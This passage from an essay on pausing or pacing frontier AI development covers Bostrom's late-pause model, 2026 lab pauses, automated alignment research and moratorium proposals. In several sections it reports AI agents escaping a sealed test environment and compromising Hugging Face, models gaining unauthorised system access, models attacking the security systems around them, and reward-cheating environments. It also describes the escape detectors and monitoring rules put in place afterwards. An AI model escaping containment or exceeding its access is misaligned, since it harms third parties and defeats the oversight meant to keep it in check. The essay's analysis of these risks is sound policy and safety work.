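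Bostrom shares many of these worries but concludes that a pause should come late. One of his models concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. It divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate delay between that point and large-scale use.

Bostrom expects only moderate safety progress in Phase 1, because researchers have to study earlier systems and guess which methods will carry over. In Phase 2 they have the real system and can run it in a confined environment, increase its abilities slowly, look for failures, and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

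The burst would not last, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. For several years after that, progress would be no faster than in Phase 1, and eventually it would become very slow.

An example with invented numbers shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose AGI is five years away, a launch today would have a 50% risk of catastrophe, and safety work reduces that risk by 5% a year. Suppose also that once AGI exists, the risk falls by a third in the first six months, by a quarter over the following year, and then by 5% a year again.

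| Plan | Launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Year 5 | 39% |
| Two-year pause before AGI | Year 7 | 35% |
| Two-year pause after AGI | Year 7 | 19% |
| AGI two years sooner, then a two-year pause | Year 5 | 21% |

The same two years reduce the risk by four percentage points if they come before AGI and by twenty if they come after it. Reaching AGI sooner and then waiting nearly halves the risk without delaying the launch. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is likewise to hurry through Phase 1 to reach the rapid safety gains earlier. The best pause after AGI usually lasts a few months or a few years.

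He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down while they scale it up and deploy it. He adds that stopping early is politically risky, because people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more.

An early pause does not use up the windfall, however. Developers could pause for two years before AGI and two years after it. In this example, the early pause does little for its length, lowering the risk at launch only from 19% to 17%. An early pause would help much more if scientists could make much faster progress before AGI, perhaps because a ban gave them time to develop a real theory of how AI systems form goals.

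### Stopping at the last moment

Developers may be unable to stop that late. Any lead is only a few months, so a two-year pause would need every close competitor to agree just as each was about to gain an enormous advantage. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period if neither was ahead, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Governments that waited until AGI existed might have too little time to negotiate such an agreement.

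Almost-finished AGI could also make the world more dangerous during a pause. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, swarms of drones, and a war over who will control the technology. He treats these dangers as reasons to keep the pause short, but someone who wants a ban could use them to argue against getting that close to AGI in the first place.

A deeper problem is that his model treats launch as the only moment when AGI itself is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose control by default once anyone builds superhuman AI, whether or not its makers decide to launch it. A system clever enough to help greatly with safety research might also be clever enough to escape from the laboratory or sabotage the research. In the example, the late pause loses its advantage over the early one if keeping the system for two years without launching it carries a risk of about 20%.

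This worry became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The agents did their damage during testing, which in Bostrom's model is part of the safe period, although they were far from superintelligent and no catastrophe followed.

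A late pause still has one advantage over an early one, because researchers can see the system they are trying to make safe. Governments might get some of the benefits of both by stopping at an intermediate point, where AI can help with alignment but can't yet escape or overpower anyone. Nobody knows where that point is, or whether developers have already passed it.

### What the company pauses of 2026 changed

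After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that that run restarted on 28 August under new security rules. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic became the second leading laboratory to announce a pause. It stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

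Both companies used the time mainly for containment and monitoring. OpenAI strengthened the barriers around programs that run AI-written code, so that one breach should no longer be enough to reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are supposed to stop the work if the monitors flag a likely serious breach and they can't rule it out within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so that this work could resume before some other projects.

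Anthropic built a detector that spots a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the attempt, and alerts a person. It put a version into its training environments and then resumed most training. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them.

An earlier stop at Anthropic probably did more for alignment itself. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including tasks that rewarded cheating, and put those back only after fixing them. The freeze did not solve the problem, since the July incidents still happened, but Anthropic suspects it prevented worse ones.

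OpenAI's new model, Astra, also did much better in tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models extremely hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is weak evidence for the value of the pause, because OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised six days after publication, warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

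These pauses show that a company can stop part of its work for a few weeks, fix known faults and start again, even in a competitive market. They are much weaker evidence about a global ban, which would last for years, cover every developer and leave governments to decide when work could resume. At the rates used in the overhang example, two weeks of progress in hardware and methods adds only about 5% to effective computing. The pauses were also too short for researchers to move abroad or for rivals to build a lead. Each company kept its most capable models, continued much of its other research and decided for itself when to resume.

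The faults were different too. Engineers can close a gap in a network in two weeks, but no one knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe. Anthropic itself distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field. It says pacing across the field needs coordination between government and industry, and it wants a lawful and verifiable way to achieve that as soon as possible.

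### Safety research with the models that exist

How much weight Belrose's fear about research deserves depends on how capable AI is when the halt begins. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would have left researchers with chatbots to study, while one that began in late 2026 would leave them with AI that can do some alignment research itself.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could reduce bad behaviour in a small open model. Teams of five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten kinds of behaviour at a time, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the scores. They could repeat this for up to two days, but could not copy answers from a stronger model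 or train on the test questions.

For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while proposals from experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the humans could not revise their ideas.

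The experiment supports both sides. The agents needed a capable model to run on, which is the kind of help Belrose and Bostrom expect from better AI. But that model already exists, and the MIRI draft would let people keep using it. Each training run was also small. Half an hour on one such chip is at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, several thousand times below the level at which the draft requires approval. Researchers could do much of this work during a ban if the research rules allowed them to study training methods for alignment.

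It is less certain whether they could prepare for much stronger systems. In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is encouraging, but Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and superintelligence would be much further ahead of anything available during a ban.

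The agents are also limited to failures that somebody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no test, and that some may appear only when an AI works for days without supervision. A halt would keep researchers from seeing failures that arise only in more capable systems, though they may miss those failures even when they have the finished system. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the 2026 incidents.

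AIs that do alignment research may also make mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of this research involves vague questions whose answers people can't reliably judge. An AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could still produce a convincing case that its successor is safe, with errors that humans and other AIs miss.

This danger is a reason not to rely on Bostrom's windfall, which comes partly from using AGI to speed up the research. If all the rapid gains in the worked example were mistaken, developers would launch believing the risk was 19% when it was about 38%. A pause of a few months would give people little time to find the errors. A twenty-year ban would give them much longer to check the reasoning, but they would have no stronger system to test it on.

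## How the objections shape proposals for a moratorium

Supporters of slower AI development disagree about which drawback of stopping matters most, and this explains many of the differences between their proposals. Those who fear losing cures want a short or narrow delay. Those who fear a permanent ban want any ban to end on a set date or when a condition is met. Those who mainly expect a reckless rival to take the lead want everyone to slow down together.

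### One company, one country or the whole world

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of halt. A developer ahead of its rivals could use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. A single government could impose a moratorium, or many governments could agree on an international prohibition. The table shows how the main objections apply to each.

| Objection | Leading developer uses up its lead | National moratorium | International prohibition |
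|---|---|---|---|
| People die waiting for cures | A few months' delay | Delay until foreign developers catch up or the government relents | Possibly decades of delay |
| The halt never ends | Very unlikely | Possible, especially if the public comes to see superintelligence as shameful | Most likely |
| Enforcers gain too much power | No new enforcers | More danger of coups and military control of AI | Some danger of a worldwide totalitarian system |
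| Less careful developers take the lead | Small danger if the pause ends in time | Serious danger, from abroad and from exempt military projects | Serious danger if countries cheat or refuse to join |
| An overhang builds up | Small | Grows with the length of the halt | Large unless the ban covers chips and research |

Bostrom finds the first kind relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends on its own. If the case for more precautions is strong, a competitor that catches up might agree to stop as well. Such a pause suits someone whose main fear is a permanent ban, but it is far too short for someone who thinks alignment will take years.

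Some people want a leading company to stop anyway. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do. Scott Alexander has argued against the strategy, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it. A company that stopped for good would soon lose its lead, so the strategy can prevent a catastrophe only if the company's example persuades its rivals or a government to act.

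A national moratorium is the hardest of the three to defend on its own, since nearly every objection applies to it. Bostrom adds that a hurried law might produce paperwork that slows useful products and leaves the real dangers untouched. A moratorium makes more sense as a step towards an international agreement, which is how Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, would use it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to to stay ahead.

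This fallback addresses the fear of losing to China and makes an endless American pause unlikely. But it also means the pause could end for a reason unrelated to safety.

An international prohibition best answers the objection that rivals would keep developing AI, but it is weakest against the objection that a pause could become permanent. It also carries its own dangers. Bostrom warns that countries might accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict, or that a pause might cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. A supporter of a pause replied that many of his objections describe a pause that fails, and that economies prospered before advanced AI. The first reply shows that a successful pause could still be good, but anyone deciding whether to campaign for one has to consider how it might fail.

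### What each proposal would stop

Four documents current in 2025 and 2026 show how far apart the proposals are. The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *Keep the Future Human* is a longer plan by Aguirre, the institute's executive director. Employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September.

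| Proposal | What it would stop | How long | What would end it | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | No fixed time | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public buy-in | Not stated, though its organisers favour controllable tools |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Full artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | "At least for a while" | A guarantee that the result would be safe and beneficial | Narrow AI, and general AI under close human control |
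| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated | Everything |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Nothing, but improvement would slow | Perhaps an extra year or two | Adequate time for safety work, confirmed by outside evaluators | Everything, including new models |

The Statement has the most supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. Signatories disagree about whether it calls for a ban. Russell denied that it was one, but another signatory wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause.

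The supporters also want different futures. In Hardin's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio talks about finding out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far". Both can support a prohibition now, but they would probably disagree about lifting it. Because the Statement requires public buy-in as well as scientific consensus, people who share Fry's view could keep the prohibition in place after scientists were satisfied. The Statement therefore offers only limited reassurance to anyone who fears that a prohibition would be permanent.

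### Keeping the benefits of AI

Aguirre's plan offers more to people who fear losing AI's benefits. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on what to do instead of building superintelligence, describes "Tool AI" that remains under human control. Such a system could fairly safely have one of three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability), or two with much more care. Developers could also combine several systems into one that is both general and capable, provided people could monitor how the parts worked together. Aguirre wants governments to fund scientific research with these tools, which he expects to speed up medicine.

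He admits that a halt would delay cures for all diseases, and calls this "a real cost". He replies that new treatments would be of little use if AI caused a war or the collapse of society, and that people can always build superintelligence later, when almost everyone will still be able to benefit. The claim that almost everyone will still benefit is nearly true if the wait is short. At the present death rate, about 4% of people now alive would die during a five-year halt and about 15% during a twenty-year halt. After fifty years, hardly anyone who is now over fifty would be alive.

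The plan may also be hard to end. Aguirre wants to wait for a guarantee, which he defines as a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a good reason to believe it. One such reason would be a mathematical proof that a program has some property, for example that a human can always shut it down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove much more. But nobody knows how to state "safe and beneficial" as a property to prove. His condition is stricter than the Statement's, since scientists could agree that a system was safe enough without any proof.

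Another way to keep the benefits is to prohibit less. One OpenAI employee wrote that he would oppose a ban on AI in general because it would deprive people of benefits and build up an overhang, but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Such a ban would sacrifice few of AI's benefits if everyone could tell which systems were dangerous. Regulators who couldn't tell would have to either ban safe systems, losing their benefits as a broad ban would, or allow dangerous ones.

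### An option to slow down

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* avoids the drawbacks of stopping AI development because it doesn't call for a stop. Its signers want the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they want these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

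The open letter from frontier lab employees called for the ability to pace AI development, so people with opposite fears could sign it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* collects their comments. One OpenAI employee promised followers who favour faster progress that he would fight "to ensure we don't pause forever" and to stop officials from setting endless conditions that nobody could meet. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that governments might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and should build the trust to make one possible.

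Preparing for a slowdown would take away almost none of the benefits that some critics fear losing. But tools that can slow every AI company for six months could probably stop them for sixty years, and the letter sets no limit on their use. Critics who fear a permanent stop would want those limits agreed when the tools are created, perhaps by making any slowdown expire unless governments voted to renew it.

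Amodei (2026) wants to start slowing down now. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment.

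Amodei also thinks that a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. Using them to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models a gold mine for this research. Belrose used a similar argument against a pause in 2023, but Amodei's version shows that it can support slowing down once models are good enough to study.

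Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A one-year delay could still benefit people alive today if it made AI slightly safer. Under Bostrom's basic timing formula, with an initial risk of 10%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 7.8%. With the present death rate instead of Bostrom's higher one, the risk only has to fall below about 9.3%.

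### Fourteen days or an extra year

It is less clear how Amodei's proposals would produce the extra year. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would start by voluntarily waiting 14 days.

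Lifland estimated how much time this would gain. The figures are medians from a model whose results are very uncertain, and the first row is based on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
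| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Even the longer waiting period would provide well under half of the year Amodei hopes for. If the delay to white-collar automation grew in proportion to the waiting period, delaying it by a full year would require a wait of around seven months for each model. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

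Even on a more generous estimate, Häggström finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI is six generations from the point where nobody can stop it, and that all progress halts during each wait. Humanity then gains 84 days (6 × 14). He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing down to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

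A waiting period is still a good answer to the fear that a moratorium would become permanent, because the restriction ends automatically for each model. It could become a long halt only if the agency kept extending it. People who fear an AI catastrophe object that it ends whether or not anyone has made the model safe. Lifland wants dangerous systems held back until developers know with high confidence how to build them safely. He expects this to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

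Restrictions under Amodei's legislation might also outlast the federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves that the federal rules would be a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. This protects the public if Congress passes a weak law, but it also means that some states could keep stricter rules after Congress relaxed its own. Someone worried about permanence should want to settle this in advance.

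### Why governments and companies refuse to stop

In the same November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He rejects it because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can probably build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could probably be built safely.

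Only the claim about benefits implies that a world without advanced AI would be a bad outcome. The worry about authoritarian states is a reason for one country not to stop alone, and it would largely disappear if inspectors could confirm that every country had stopped. The claim about safety is a prediction that developers can avoid a disaster without a ban. If it is right, a ban gives up the benefits of AI unnecessarily, but the ban may save everyone's life if the prediction is wrong.

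President Trump refuses to slow AI down mainly because of competition. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he had promised never to hold the technology back. His administration has accepted some smaller steps. Amodei welcomed its plans for a hotline with China to report AI incidents and an accord recommending outside evaluators at American companies.

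The argument for winning the AI race assumes that the winner will control what it builds. *Keep The Future Human* rejects this assumption and says the race between the United States and China will decide which country superintelligence takes over first. If Trump is right about control, losing the race could be terrible for the United States, but his argument still doesn't show whether the world would be worse off if neither country raced.

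China's response to Amodei's plan shows how fear of losing the AI race can prevent an agreement that would ease that fear. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to prevent China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, and to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Chinese leaders have reason to reject a slowdown that would leave their country permanently behind. Dropping the restrictions might make an agreement easier to reach, but would make cheating more dangerous.

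AI companies face the same problem among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace AI development so that society has time to protect itself. A company can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. Its refusal is evidence that a voluntary halt would fail, but not a reason to oppose one that binds everyone.

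Some American lawmakers have gone further than the president. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on companies to immediately agree on a common framework for pacing AI development. They want it to last until progress on alignment and safety has demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems. The lawmakers give companies no way to measure when this condition is met, since progress in safety and progress in ability have no common unit.

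Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the push for a moratorium on data centres was becoming mainstream among House Democrats. On its own, this would be a poor substitute for a ban on superintelligence. It would not reliably prevent the danger from superintelligence, because researchers could keep improving their methods on the computers they already had. It would also cause much of the harm that critics of a ban fear, because hospitals and other users of ordinary AI would face a shortage of computing power.

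### What Americans told pollsters

The Future of Life Institute released a national American poll with its 2025 Statement. According to Hardin, 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a summary saying that almost two-thirds want superhuman AI held back until it is "proven" safe. The difference matters because proof could take much longer than scientific agreement.

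The announcement gives no separate figure for people who would never allow superintelligence. Someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who wants a five-year pause could both say that developers should wait until superintelligence is safe. The 64% is therefore good evidence of support for a conditional delay, though it comes from an organisation that campaigns for one, and it is not evidence of support for a permanent ban.

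Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstates the results even more when he says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to count everyone outside the 5%, including people who had no opinion or would welcome a race under stricter rules. To find out how many people want a permanent ban, pollsters would have to ask whether developers should be free to build superintelligence if scientists agreed that it was safe.

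### Whether to admit that a ban would be bad

Campaigners have to decide how much to say about the downsides of succeeding. Admitting that never building superintelligence would be a great loss might reassure people who fear a permanent ban, or it might give them an excuse to oppose any ban.

*Pacing the Frontier* begins with the hope that AI could create a dramatically better future. Soares criticised it for "softpedaling". He pointed out that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a warning about it by promising better commutes. He also objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because that potential includes killing everyone.

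Mowshowitz agrees that the letter understates the danger, but thinks stronger wording would have lost it important signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of its release, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The writers got this support partly by writing about "pacing" instead of a pause or a shutdown, and by asking only for preparations.

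Soares objects that the letter puts the benefits first and leaves the danger vague. A campaigner can avoid both faults and still be honest about the downsides of a ban. Soares does not object to admitting those downsides, and has himself written that permanently giving up superintelligence would be catastrophically bad. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Amodei, whose essays open with AI's great promise and, in Mowshowitz's view, assert without argument that careful work will make it safe.

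Admitting that a pause or ban has drawbacks is likely to help campaigners. By promising to resist an endless pause, the OpenAI employee could support the letter publicly without abandoning followers who want AI to end disease and death. Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause can polarise opinion, radicalise some supporters and make AI companies unite against safety researchers. Campaigners who share some of their opponents' hopes are less likely to provoke this. He also warns that if governments ignore the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who made them. Someone who had said that a ban was justified only if the risk was high could more easily admit that the risk had turned out lower.

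The admission could also lose supporters. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Statement, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and people who agree with him may have little interest in a campaign to build it later. Politicians who hear that both choices are bad may settle for a compromise like the 14-day wait. A blunt demand for a ban can be useful even if it fails. Bostrom thinks governments might fund more safety research as a more acceptable alternative to pausing.

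The number of signatures can't settle the dispute, because the two documents were open to different groups. The Statement was open to the public and attracted over 50,000 people, while *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of a few companies and attracted about 1,200. A fair test would compare how similar groups of people respond to two appeals that differ only in whether they include the admission. It would also need to measure support for lifting a ban, because a campaign that never mentions the benefits of superintelligence might win a ban more easily but leave people less prepared to end it.
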